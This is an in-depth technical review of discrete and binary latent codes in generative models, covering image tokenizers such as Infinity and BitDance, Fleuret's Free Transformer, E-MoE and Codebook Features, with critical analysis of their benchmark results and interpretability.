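The damage is smaller when the context nearly settles each bit. If the two bits always match and are both 1 in 99 per cent of cases, sampling them separately gives unequal bits only about 2 per cent of the time. Infinity can also use later grids to correct mistakes in earlier ones. During training, the program flips up to 30 per cent of a grid's bits at random and recalculates what the finer grids must add to correct the result. This lowered gFID from 9.76 to 3.33, while flipping bits without recalculating lowered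 it only to 9.69.

### BitDance's diffusion head

Ai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *BitDance*, replace the separate classifiers with a small network that generates all the bits of a code together. Their tokenizer uses LFQ with WeTok's grouping, in three versions:

| Grid for a 256 × 256 image | Bits per code | Bits per image | Pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 8,192 | 24.90 |
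| 8 × 8 | 128 | 8,192 | 23.26 |
| 8 × 8 | 256 | 16,384 | 25.29 |

The 2^256 possible codes come from packing more bits into fewer positions, so the number is less extreme than it sounds. At the same rate of 8,192 bits, the finer grid with shorter codes was more accurate. The 16 × 16 grid, rather than the version with 256 bits per code, also produced the paper's best generation scores.

The small network, which Ai and colleagues call a binary diffusion head, treats a code as a point in d-dimensional space whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data by small steps. In training, the program mixes a true code x with Gaussian noise ε:

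x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the code). The head receives x_t, t and the transformer's summary of the image so far, and it predicts the original code, f. To generate a code, it starts from noise and repeatedly moves the point towards its current prediction:

x_{t+Δ} = x_t + Δ × (f − x_t)/(1 − t)

At the end, the program takes the sign of each coordinate.

In the example of two equal bits, the only valid points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A perfectly trained head predicts the average of the two, weighted by how probable each is given x_t. Both points have equal coordinates, so their average does too. A point that starts at the noise (0.5, −0.3) moves in four steps to (0.38, −0.23), (0.27, −0.13), (0.28, 0.08) and (1.00, 1.00). The gap between the coordinates shrinks at every step, so the bits come out equal. Starting points whose coordinates sum to less than zero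 end at (−1, −1), so each pair comes up half the time.

In a test with a 242-million-parameter version of BitDance, the diffusion head did better than separate bit classifiers, with a gFID of 1.79 against 8.37. A softmax ran out of memory. Infinity's apparently opposite result came from a different comparison. It tested separate classifiers against a softmax, using 16 bits per code, in a model that can repair a bad code in a later grid. BitDance has 32 bits per code and no later grid, so an impossible combination of bits stays in the image.

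BitDance applies diffusion to bits that an encoder has learned, one small group of codes at a time. Ai and colleagues say they are the first to apply diffusion to binary tokens, a claim that needs qualifying because Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) had already done something similar in *Analog Bits*. They trained diffusion models on bits written as real numbers and applied a threshold at the end, but their bits encoded pixel values and caption words.

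The same head can generate several neighbouring codes together, a method called next-patch diffusion. The transformer processes the grid in square patches, and codes within a patch can depend on each other as well as on earlier patches. Earlier generators that predict codes in parallel usually sample each one independently, which can produce mismatched codes, just as sampling two equal bits independently can produce unequal ones. For a 16 × 16 grid, patches of 2 × 2 codes reduce 256 steps to 64, and patches of 4 × 4 reduce them to 16. The gFID was 1.68 with single codes, 1.69 with four at a time and 1.91 with sixteen. The sixteen-code version made 90 images a second on one graphics processor. RandAR, an earlier parallel generator with 1.4 billion parameters, made 10 a second with a gFID of 2.15. In a shorter run, preventing codes within a patch from depending on each other worsened gFID from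 1.98 to 2.07.

For text-to-image generation, Ai and colleagues built a version of BitDance on a 14-billion-parameter language model. It scored 0.86 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions. Infinity scored 0.73, and Qwen-Image, a diffusion model with continuous latents, scored 0.87. After extra training to predict 64 codes at once, BitDance made a 1,024 × 1,024 image in 12.4 seconds, while Qwen-Image took 20.3 seconds.

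### Lost diversity

Bitwise prediction can also make the pictures for one prompt too similar. In *DiverseAR*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2025) generated 50 images for each of 50 prompts and measured the variety among images for the same prompt with LPIPS, which uses a vision network to compare images and gives higher scores to more varied sets. The two-billion-parameter Infinity scored 0.56, compared with 0.71 for LlamaGen and 0.73 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5. The eight-billion-parameter Infinity scored 0.37.

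Yang and colleagues traced this to the first, coarsest grid, where only about 10 per cent of the bits vary between samples. Infinity drops unlikely values before it samples, so if one value of a bit has a probability above 0.97, it always picks that value. Yang and colleagues blame both the overconfident classifiers and the fact that a bit has only two values. But 32 bits still allow four billion codes, so the main fault is probably that Infinity applies the cut-off to each bit separately. If the likelier value of every bit has a probability just above 0.97, the most likely code has a probability of only about 0.97^32 = 0.38. Infinity would then choose a different code about 62 per cent of the time without the cut-off, but never with it.

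The remedy flattens the probabilities in the early grids so that the more likely value of each bit has a set average probability, which rises from 0.60 to 0.90. It then tries eight starting points and continues with the one where the model's confidence is highest. This raised diversity from 0.56 to 0.67 and the GenEval score from 0.72 to 0.76. Flattening by a large fixed amount raised diversity to 0.76 but cut GenEval to 0.59. Part of that loss may occur because bits that depend on each other are sampled separately. If two bits should be equal but each is sampled separately with a 0.60 probability of the same value, they differ 48 per cent of the time.

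A diffusion head removes the independence between bits, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one. BitDance's low diversity score gives some cause for concern. It scored 0.177 in English on the diversity part of OneIG, a text-to-image benchmark, which was the lowest of the four generators in its comparison that generate images code by code or vector by vector. The diffusion model Z-Image-Turbo scored even lower, at 0.139, so binary codes are not the only possible cause of low diversity.

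### Discrete codes against continuous vectors

Generating an image piece by piece doesn't require discrete codes. MAR, which Tianhong Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts continuous vectors and uses a small diffusion network to sample each one. It therefore avoids quantisation error altogether. Two later generators, SphereAR and xAR, also use continuous vectors, and SphereAR keeps them on a sphere. Ai and colleagues list these ImageNet scores:

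| Generator | Latent variables | gFID, smallest version | gFID, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | continuous | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| SphereAR | continuous, on a sphere | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| xAR | continuous | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| BitDance | binary | 1.68 | 1.24 |

The smallest versions have between 172 and 242 million parameters, and the largest have about a billion. BitDance is slightly better than xAR at the small size and ties with it at the large size. The best score overall is 1.13, from RAE, a continuous diffusion model that relies on features from a separately trained vision network.

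The strongest evidence for discrete codes is a test in which Ai and colleagues kept the same generator and changed only the tokenizer. BitDance had a gFID of 1.79 with its binary tokenizer, 3.16 with MAR's continuous autoencoder and 4.84 with another continuous one. They attribute the difference to small errors in continuous vectors, which accumulate as the model generates the image. With binary codes, the model keeps only the sign of each value after generating each code, which removes these errors. This explanation is consistent with WeTok's stability under repeated encoding.

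The test doesn't show that the codes have to be discrete, though. Its two continuous autoencoders came from other systems, and neither confines its vectors to a limited region. SphereAR confines its vectors without quantising them and closes much of the gap. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting where the vectors can lie.

Speed is also weak evidence for or against binary codes. NextStep-1, a 14-billion-parameter generator with continuous vectors, took 402 seconds to make an image, while BitDance took 12.4 seconds. But NextStep-1 predicts one vector at a time, whereas BitDance predicts 64 codes at once, and a diffusion head could in principle generate continuous vectors in patches too.

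Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion model on small ImageNet pictures with pixel values written either as ordinary numbers or as bits. The gFID was worse with bits (4.84) than with numbers (3.43). Both versions contain the same information, but the bit values don't show that 127 and 128 are neighbouring shades, since all eight bits change between them. BitDance's encoder can learn a more convenient arrangement, so learned codes need not have this handicap.

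### Whether a single bit means anything

None of the papers on these binary image tokenizers shows that a single bit means something to a person. They measure reconstruction, generation, memory and speed. No paper labels a bit by looking at some images and then tests the label on others, or sets one bit by hand and compares the effect with that of setting a random bit. Infinity flips bits during training, but it flips many at once to imitate errors.

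Individual bits would be the natural thing to test, because there are far too many whole codes to label. Thirty-two bits give 4.3 billion possible codes, but a reader with a reliable label for each bit could describe all of them. The 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, each encoded on a 16 × 16 grid, contain only 328 million positions, so at least 92 per cent of the possible codes never occur in them. Zhuang and colleagues list 100 per cent codebook usage at this size, but they presumably count usage within each group of bits.

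Nothing in the training encourages such labels. The entropy term rewards bits that are confident and evenly used. A scrambled bit can be both, like the one in the earlier cats-and-dogs example.

Chen and colleagues' pixel bits have a clear meaning, but only because the researchers defined it. For example, the highest bit of a colour value is 1 when the value is at least 128. When they assigned the bit strings to pixel values at random, gFID worsened from 4.84 to 8.76, so an orderly meaning can make bits easier to generate. BitDance's tokenizer doesn't benefit from this, because its training finishes before the generator's begins.

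## The Free Transformer: random binary codes inside a language model

The image generators above have to learn which codes to choose, which gets harder as the number of possible codes grows. The Free Transformer, a language model that Fleuret published in October 2025, avoids this problem by drawing its codes at random. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, it draws 16 bits and feeds them into the middle of the network. The bits get their meaning during training, when an encoder that can see the whole text chooses them and the rest of the network learns to predict text that fits them.

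### A coin the model can't see

An ordinary language model makes random choices only when it samples tokens. Fleuret gives the example of a model trained on positive and negative film reviews. The model has no separate step for choosing which kind to write, so it samples the first few tokens and then has to estimate from them whether the review is positive or negative.

A coin makes the cost easier to calculate. Toss a fair coin Z, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then write down its value many times, getting each copy wrong with probability ε. If the coin shows heads, a model that knows this gives the next symbol a probability of 1 − ε of being 1. A model without the coin has to infer it. After k ones and m zeros, the probability of the symbols so far is (1 − ε)^k ε^m under heads and ε^k (1 − ε)^m under tails, so

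P(next is 1) = [(1 − ε)^(k+1) ε^m + ε^(k+1) (1 − ε)^m] / [(1 − ε)^k ε^m + ε^k (1 − ε)^m]

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.82 after a single 1 and 0.899 after three, while the model that knows the coin uses 0.9 from the start. After a 1 and a 0 the evidence cancels and the estimate falls to 0.5, but the informed model stays at 0.9. (The formulas printed in the paper swap the two outcomes, which gives 0.18 instead of 0.82. Fleuret's slides for a talk on the model have them the right way round.)

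Both models can represent the same distribution over strings, so giving a model the coin's outcome doesn't make it more expressive. Fleuret argues that inferring hidden choices uses up capacity, and that a few misleading tokens can make the rest of the output go wrong. He also suspects that concepts inferred from tokens this way may fail on unfamiliar inputs. One could put a label such as "negative" before every training review, but someone would have to know in advance which labels matter. The Free Transformer is meant to find useful hidden variables during ordinary training, without such labels.

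### From 16 bits to one code

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block computes a query, a key and a value for every position in the text, compares each query with the keys of other positions, and takes a weighted average of their values. Language models use causal blocks, in which each position has access only to itself and earlier positions.

The first half of the Free Transformer's blocks works as usual and produces one vector per token. During training, an extra block, the encoder, processes these vectors. It is non-causal, so the code for the first token can depend on the last token. Its queries come from a single learned vector repeated at every position, not from the tokens. Fleuret chose this design to discourage the encoder from copying each token into its own code and to encourage it to capture properties of the whole text.

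The encoder outputs 16 numbers per token. A step called the binary mapper turns each number ℓ into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), and samples a bit that is 1 with that probability. The 16 bits form a code number between 0 and 65,535, which selects a vector from a learned table. The next block adds this vector to its input when it computes keys and values, but not queries. Because that block is causal, a code can affect only its own position and later ones. The remaining blocks run normally.

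During generation, the model draws each new token's code uniformly from the 65,536 possibilities, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. It needs the encoder only for the prompt, where the codes have to fit tokens that already exist.

The table of vectors is in effect a codebook, though the encoder selects an entry by setting bits rather than by finding the nearest vector. The paper puts the overhead at 3.6 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) and 3.1 per cent for one with 8 billion (8B). These figures are one extra block divided by the model's existing 28 or 32. They leave out the table, which in the 8B model has 65,536 × 4,096 = 268 million weights, or roughly another 3 per cent. Looking up an entry, however, takes almost no computation.

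To pass gradients through the sampling, the binary mapper uses a version of the straight-through estimator. Write Y_d for the output at place d, which is 1 for the sampled code and 0 for all others, and G_d for the probability of code d, which is the product of its bits' probabilities. The mapper outputs

Y_d + G_d − sg(G_d)

The decoder receives only the sampled code, but the gradient flows through the probabilities of all 65,536 codes.

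Take two bits with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 of being 1. The codes 00, 10, 01 and 11 then have probabilities 0.12, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.32. Suppose the mapper samples 10, and let g stand for the gradient of the loss at each code's place in the output. The gradient for the first bit's probability is

0.6 × (g₁₀ − g₀₀) + 0.4 × (g₁₁ − g₀₁)

Each bracket estimates the effect of switching the first bit from 0 to 1, and the weights are the probabilities of the second bit's values. The estimate is biased because the decoder received only one of the four codes, and the slope at that code is used to estimate the effects of the other three.

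### An allowance for every token

The prior is uniform, so the KL divergence at position t is

D_t = 16 log 2 + Σ_z q(z) log q(z)

where q is the encoder's distribution over the 65,536 codes. In bits, this is 16 minus the entropy of q. Small leanings add up: giving all sixteen bits a probability of 0.6 costs 0.46 bits, nearly as much as the 0.53 bits for a single bit at 0.9.

The training loss adds a free-bits penalty to the usual cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the true next token:

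loss = cross-entropy + (1/T) × Σ_t max(0, D_t − κ)

Here T is the number of tokens and κ is the allowance for each. Unused allowance doesn't carry over between tokens. But the encoder has access to the whole text, so it can use the codes of easy tokens to describe a hard one that comes later.

The allowance is meant to prevent posterior collapse. Fleuret trains from scratch, which probably also helps. A finished language model already fits the data without using the code, and according to *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026), starting from one biases training towards ignoring the code.

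### Synthetic strings at four allowances

To find out what the encoder puts into the codes, Fleuret trained a small Free Transformer on artificial strings. Each string starts as 64 underscores. Eight copies of a random capital letter replace eight consecutive underscores at a random position, and then every character has a 1 in 16 chance of turning into an exclamation mark. The prompt gives the letter, so the model chooses only the position and the exclamation marks.

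He generated some strings with fresh random codes for each, and others in groups that shared one set of codes. Whatever stays the same within a group must come from the codes. The totals in this table assume 66 tokens, including the two in the prompt:

| Allowance per token | Total allowance | What the codes determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | about 1 bit | almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | about 8 bits | the position of the letters |
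| 1 bit | 66 bits | the position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 528 bits | the whole string, and generation failed |

The number of bits needed explains most of this. The eight letters can start in 57 places, so encoding their position takes log₂ 57 = 5.8 bits. Encoding the exclamation marks takes 0.337 bits per character, or 21.6 bits in all. One bit is too few for the position, eight bits are enough for the position but not for the marks, and 66 bits are more than enough for both.

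With an allowance of 8 bits per token, strings generated from random codes had scattered letters, and one contained an F although the prompt specified O. Describing a string takes only about 27 bits. The remaining 500 bits of allowance let the encoder use combinations of codes that random sampling almost never produces, so the decoder had not been trained on the randomly sampled codes it received during generation.

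Milder damage may already have started at 1 bit. In the five strings printed for that setting with fresh codes, 44 of the 320 characters (14 per cent) are exclamation marks, compared with about 6 per cent in the training data. The strings printed for the two lower allowances have too few exclamation marks, so a difference in how the models sample tokens could partly explain the excess at 1 bit.

### Benchmark scores

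For the main experiments, Fleuret trained 1.5B models on 47 billion tokens and 8B models on 200 billion, with allowances of 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2 bits. The baselines were ordinary transformers of the same design. He kept the training settings that engineers had tuned for those baselines, which probably puts the Free Transformer at a disadvantage.

The largest relative gains came from the small models. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the score rose from 0.055 to 0.085 with an allowance of 1 bit. The paper lists this as a gain of 56 per cent, but the model solved only five more problems, 14 instead of 9. On MBPP, another programming test, the score rose at every allowance, from 0.112 to as high as 0.152. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the small models scored about 0.25, which is no better than guessing among the four choices. On two tests of factual recall, Natural Questions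 and TriviaQA, the Free Transformer did worse than the baseline at all four allowances.

The 8B results were uneven. MBPP improved at every allowance, from 0.278 to between 0.298 and 0.330, but BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 0.705 to as low as 0.632. On CommonsenseQA, the baseline scored 0.356, and the Free Transformer scored 0.292 with a quarter of a bit, 0.450 with half a bit and 0.346 with one bit. It would be strange for a real nine-point gain at half a bit to disappear at both a quarter of a bit and one bit, so much of the unevenness is probably random variation between training runs.

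Fleuret picked half a bit for a longer run on a trillion tokens. Fleuret's slides add a second long run with one bit:

| Benchmark | Baseline | 1/2 bit | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 0.268 | 0.299 | 0.262 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.428 | 0.440 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.321 | 0.331 | 0.347 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.609 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
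| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.542 | 0.535 | 0.555 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.724 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 0.473 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.569 |

The gain on MMLU is the most convincing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance variation in the questions can't explain a three-point gain, and the gain is nearly as large when averaged over the last third of training (0.567 to 0.596). The HumanEval+ gain is five problems, and it disappears in the one-bit model. The baseline's poor final score explains part of the jump on BoolQ. Averaged over the last third of training, the baseline scored 0.755 and the one-bit model scored 0.781.

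Even for MMLU, there is only one training run per setting and no baseline with an extra block to match the added computation. There is also some doubt about the multiple-choice scores. They are based on the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, which depend on the codes. Fleuret doesn't say whether the codes for an answer's tokens were random or came from the encoder, which could have read the answer. This doubt doesn't apply to the programming and mathematics tests, because the model has to generate its answers.

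Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark runs. A public PyTorch reimplementation, *Free Transformer*, makes small experiments easy and comes with its own synthetic data, but such experiments are far smaller than training 8B models on a trillion tokens. Fleuret says that "lots of arbitrary design choices" remain to be tested and that it is unclear whether the method will work at very large scale. He also only tried injecting the codes in the middle of the network.

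### Collapse at four bits

With an allowance of 4 bits per token, cross-entropy collapsed in both sizes of model because the encoder was passing the text itself to the decoder. Benchmark scores collapsed too, even though lower cross-entropy usually indicates a better model.

Fleuret points to the baseline's cross-entropy as the reason. The 8B baseline reached 1.8 nats per token, or 1.8/0.693 = 2.6 bits, so a decoder that already has the earlier tokens needs on average another 2.6 bits to identify the next one. An allowance of 4 bits can supply that, but 2 bits can't. Individual tokens may need far more than 4 bits, but the encoder can spread their description over earlier positions. The same argument applies to the 1.5B model, which needs about 2.9 bits. A run with an allowance of 3 bits, just above both figures, would test this explanation more closely, but the paper doesn't report one.

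This is a severe case of reliance on training-only information. *Breaking Free from Sequential Thinking*, a blog post explaining the model, attributes the text's coherence with random codes to the decoder having learned to interpret codes in training. The 4-bit decoder also learned to interpret codes, but it came to rely on them too heavily. Text stays coherent only if random codes resemble those the encoder produced in training, so the bit allowance must be small enough to ensure that they do.

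### Adding the KL divergence to the score

Language models are usually compared by cross-entropy, but the Free Transformer's cross-entropy is not comparable to a baseline's because its decoder receives information from an encoder that has read the tokens being predicted. The variational bound corrects for this by adding the KL divergence, labelled "How much we cheat" in Fleuret's slides, to the cross-entropy. It adds the full KL divergence, including the part that the training loss does not penalise.

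The coin example shows why the KL divergence has to be counted. A model without the coin gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the first symbol, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. If an encoder sees the symbol and picks the matching side of the coin with probability 0.9, the decoder's cross-entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The KL divergence adds 0.53 bits, so the total is still 1 bit. Counting only the cross-entropy would suggest a saving of more than half.

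The paper doesn't report enough to make this correction. It gives the cross-entropy of the 8B models as about 1.8 nats, with differences of around 0.01 between allowances, and reports that the KL divergence soon falls below the allowance and stays there. With an allowance of half a bit, the divergence could be anything from zero to 0.35 nats. The bound for the Free Transformer is therefore between about 1.8 and 2.15 nats per token, so it could match the baseline or be clearly worse. The true likelihood may also be better than the bound.

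The codes probably carry little of the detail of ordinary text. Raising the allowance from a quarter of a bit to 2 bits gives the encoder room for another 1.2 nats per token, yet cross-entropy fell by only about 0.01, so the encoder either left most of that room unused or sent information that barely helped to predict the text. This is compatible with the film-review story, because a single bit for "positive" or "negative" in a review of 500 tokens is only 0.002 bits per token.

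Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, count the KL divergence in full and use the codes to carry all the information about the text. Their model also draws a uniform random code for each token, from 512 possibilities, but does so to generate text faster. An autoregressive model, which predicts one token at a time, assigns each possible next token a share of the codes equal to that token's probability. A token with probability 1/4 gets 128 codes, and the encoder picks one of these at random. The KL divergence is then log₂(512/128) = 2 bits, which equals the token's loss under an ordinary language model.

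A decoder learns to turn a block of 16 such codes into 16 tokens at once. Random codes work at generation because each token is already assigned the right share of them. Passing whole tokens through the codes therefore does no harm if the encoder's codes are as evenly spread as the random ones, although it ruined the Free Transformer at 4 bits. After further training, a 1.3B model of this kind matched or beat an identically trained autoregressive model on mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and generated answers 2.3 to 5.7 times faster.

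### How much E-MoE relies on its codes

The Free Transformer experiments don't show how much information the codes carry or whether the model needs them when it generates. In *E-MoE*, Ivanov, Kolesov and colleagues (2026) measured both for a masked diffusion language model that also has discrete latent variables. Masked diffusion models start with every token hidden and reveal several at each step. They usually predict the tokens in a step independently, so they can mix "New York" and "San Diego" into "New Diego". Sampling the bits of an image code separately causes the same problem.

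E-MoE gets its codes from a mixture of experts, in which each block contains several sub-networks and a router sends each token to one of them. It has 12 blocks with eight experts each, so a token's route can carry at most 12 × 3 = 36 bits. During training, the router chooses routes from the complete text and also learns to predict them from the partly hidden text. The loss penalises any KL divergence between the two sets of choices, with no free allowance. During generation, the router samples from its prediction, so the prior is learned rather than uniform.

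On news sentences, the KL divergence settled at about 0.65 nats, or 0.94 bits, per token. VADD, a similar model with a continuous Gaussian latent variable, settled at 0.14 nats, even though its training slowly raised the weight of the KL term from zero to prevent collapse. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the discrete latent stays in use while the continuous one is close to collapse. However, VADD has one latent vector for the whole text, while E-MoE makes a choice for every token in every block, which may explain the difference as much as discreteness does.

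Text quality also improved when the model had few steps. The measure is generative perplexity, which is lower when GPT-2, an older language model, finds the text less surprising:

| Steps for 128 tokens | No latent variable | VADD (continuous) | E-MoE (discrete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,433.8 | 1,270.8 | 643.8 |
| 2 | 997.5 | 763.2 | 383.7 |
| 8 | 260.5 | 220.7 | 174.9 |
| 128 | 126.3 | 118.4 | 126.3 |

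With 128 steps, the model reveals about one token at a time, so the codes have little left to coordinate and the advantage disappears. An ordinary autoregressive model scored 68. Even E-MoE's text from one or two steps is mostly nonsense.

To test whether generation depends on the random routes, Ivanov and colleagues made the trained model always choose the likeliest expert instead of sampling one. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.72 with one step and 2.14 with two. They attribute the gain to the random choice of routes, not to the number of parameters. That is mostly right, but even without sampling, the model kept 44 per cent of its improvement over the version without a latent variable at one step, and 27 per cent at two. The extra experts probably account for some of this remaining improvement, since E-MoE has 536 million parameters in total and that version has 139 million, although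 E-MoE uses only about 139 million for any one token.

Ivanov and colleagues also give a likelihood comparison, which the Free Transformer paper lacks. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the total, including the KL divergence, was 0.077 bits per pixel for the model without a latent variable, 0.064 for VADD and 0.062 for E-MoE. Adding a latent variable can therefore lower the total, though this result comes from small images and networks with a few million parameters. On text, they report the KL divergence and the reconstruction loss only as training curves.

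### What a reader could learn from a code

Fleuret examined what the codes encoded only in the synthetic strings. The evidence for a causal effect there is good, because holding the codes fixed kept the letters at nearly the same position and drawing new codes moved them. But he held all the codes of a string fixed together. He didn't identify a code that means "start at position 20", insert it in other strings and check where the letters went.

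There is no such evidence for real text. The Decoder's *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making* describes the model as choosing the direction of a text before writing it. The film-review example works that way, but nobody has shown that any code in the 1.5B or 8B models separates positive reviews from negative ones.

The allowance limits how much a reader could learn from a single code. On average, a code can't carry more information about the text than its KL divergence, which stays below half a bit in the main 8B model. That is too little to settle even one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The code has 16 bits, so on average at least 15.5 of them are noise. Most of the 65,536 codes must therefore carry nearly the same information about the text as other codes, so they can't pass the test of distinctness individually.

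Individual bits might be easier to interpret than whole codes, since there are only 16 to label. The encoder could use one bit for sentiment and leave the others random, so that half of all codes meant "positive" and half meant "negative". The design allows this but doesn't encourage it, because the decoder receives only the code's number, not its separate bits. Codes that differ in a single bit have separate vectors in the table, and nothing keeps those vectors similar. Training would have to push 32,768 vectors in the same direction before the bit had a consistent effect.

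Anyone with the trained weights could check for this by comparing the average of the table's vectors over all codes in which a given bit is 1 with the average over all codes in which it is 0. They could also repeat the synthetic test on real prompts by generating several continuations with the same codes and several with freshly drawn codes, then comparing what the continuations in each set share. Fleuret does not report either experiment.

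## Codebook Features: vector quantisation at every layer of a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put bottlenecks at every layer of a language model, aiming to make its internal state readable. The Free Transformer has only one bottleneck, halfway through the network, and most of each of its codes is noise. Tamkin et al. added codebooks to trained models and trained them further. To interpret a code, they looked at the texts that activated it, guessed what it represented, then switched it on by hand to see whether the output changed as expected.

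### Superposition

A network's neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's vector, are hard to interpret one at a time because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts. It could use the direction (1, 0) for dragons, (−0.5, 0.87) for fire and (−0.5, −0.87) for princesses. The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them. A later layer can still detect fire by multiplying the two neurons' activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results, which gives 1 for fire and −0.5 for either of the others. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But someone who studies the neurons one at a time will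 find no clear pattern in either.

A codebook can have far more entries than the layer has neurons. In this example, three entries would be enough to give each concept its own code.

### A sum of the most similar codes

The bottleneck replaces an activation vector a with the sum of the k codes most similar to it:

a → Σ_{i in S} c_i

Here S is the set of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a, which is

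sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (‖a‖ ‖c_i‖)

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Each chosen code enters the sum with a weight of 1, so a code is either on or off. When only one code is chosen (k = 1), the method is ordinary vector quantisation, except that it chooses the code by angle instead of distance.

For the earlier vector (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the two highest similarities are 0.98 and 0.22. With k = 2, the output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which has a squared error of 0.65, compared with 0.05 for k = 1. The rule picks each code for its own similarity to the activation, regardless of how close the sum of the codes is to it. Training therefore has to adjust the codes until their sums are useful.

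Each transformer block has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part is made up of several heads that work in parallel, and the MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that connects all the blocks. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of every attention head, every MLP, or both, just before that output is added to the stream. The residual stream stays continuous.

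Training combines the usual cross-entropy loss, L_LM, with a reconstruction loss, L_MSE:

L_MSE = MSE(C(a), sg(a))

L = L_LM + λ L_MSE

Here C(a) is the bottleneck's output, MSE is the mean squared error, sg stops the gradient as before, and λ is 1. The reconstruction loss works like the VQ-VAE's codebook term, and it also stops the codes from growing, which the similarity rule would otherwise allow. There is no commitment term. The straight-through estimator passes gradients past the choice of codes, and unchosen codes get no gradient.

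The whole network needed further training. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on the larger of their two language models. Next-token accuracy was 46.2 per cent when they trained the network and codebooks together, 31.2 per cent when they froze the network and trained only the codebooks, and 38.5 per cent when they started from random weights. The codes therefore describe a modified network, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, and the original model may have worked differently.

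### How many bits get through

The order of the k codes doesn't matter, so a codebook with C entries can send at most log₂(C choose k) bits at each position. An appendix to the paper gives these figures for 10,000 entries, rounded up:

| What passes to the next step | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 100 codes | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

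In a summary published by the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues say the bottleneck cuts the information in an activation by a factor of more than 100, usually with a loss of less than 5 per cent in next-token accuracy. That factor is misleading for their main language model, which has 16 attention heads per layer, each with its own codebook. Each head outputs only 1,024/16 = 64 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take 1,024 bits, which eight codes reduce by a factor of about 11. They also tried 64 codes per head, which can carry up to about 554 bits, more than the 256 bits needed to store the 64 numbers at 4 bits each.

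The limit also applies only to information that must pass through the codes. If only the attention heads have codebooks, that means everything a position receives from the rest of the text. With 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and eight codes (91 bits) per head, the limit is 24 × 16 × 91 = 34,944 bits per token. Information about the current token is not limited in this way, because it can travel through the residual stream and the MLPs.

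### A machine with 100 states

To test the codes against known concepts, Tamkin and colleagues generated data with a finite state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. It had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and could move from each to any of ten others with equal probability. A small four-layer transformer learned to continue sequences such as 18-00-39, reading and writing them one digit at a time.

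They measured how often the transitions in the generated sequences were ones the machine allows:

| Codebooks | Allowed transitions, % |
|---|---|
| None | 96.77 |
| Attention heads only, k = 1 | 96.39 |
| Attention heads and MLPs, k = 1 | 63.65 |
| Attention heads and MLPs, k = 4 | 76.32 |
| Attention heads and MLPs, k = 16 | 91.53 |
| Attention heads and MLPs, k = 128 | 95.82 |

All the detailed analysis of codes uses the model in the third row, which broke the machine's rules in more than a third of its transitions. Next-digit accuracy hardly reveals the problem, because the random transitions make much of the sequence impossible to predict. This model scored 45.27 per cent, compared with 46.36 per cent without codebooks. Performance recovered with k = 128, but each MLP outputs only 128 numbers, so it then had as many active codes as neurons. The paper doesn't report how readable the codes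 were in the more accurate models.

In the third-row model, many codes in the last three MLPs matched a single state. Others matched a combination of a state and the digit after it. The machine allows 686 such combinations, and a layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each combination to have its own.

Tamkin and colleagues treated each state code as a detector and measured its precision, the share of its activations that occurred in the right state. They compared each code with the neuron that detected the same state most precisely, setting the neuron's threshold so that it caught the same share of the state's occurrences as the code. Average precision was 97.1 per cent for codes and 70.5 per cent for the best neurons. This is strong evidence that the codes respond consistently to their states, but single neurons are easy to beat. If the network uses superposition, it represents states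 as combinations of neurons, and the experiment didn't test how well such combinations detect them.

While the model was processing one state, they then replaced its active MLP codes with the codes for another state and let the rest of the network run. Averaged over 500 random pairs of states, the predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for the new state. Replacing the code in only one MLP, or only the attention codes, had a much smaller effect. The shift is good evidence of a causal effect, since a random change would rarely produce the predictions for one particular state out of 100.

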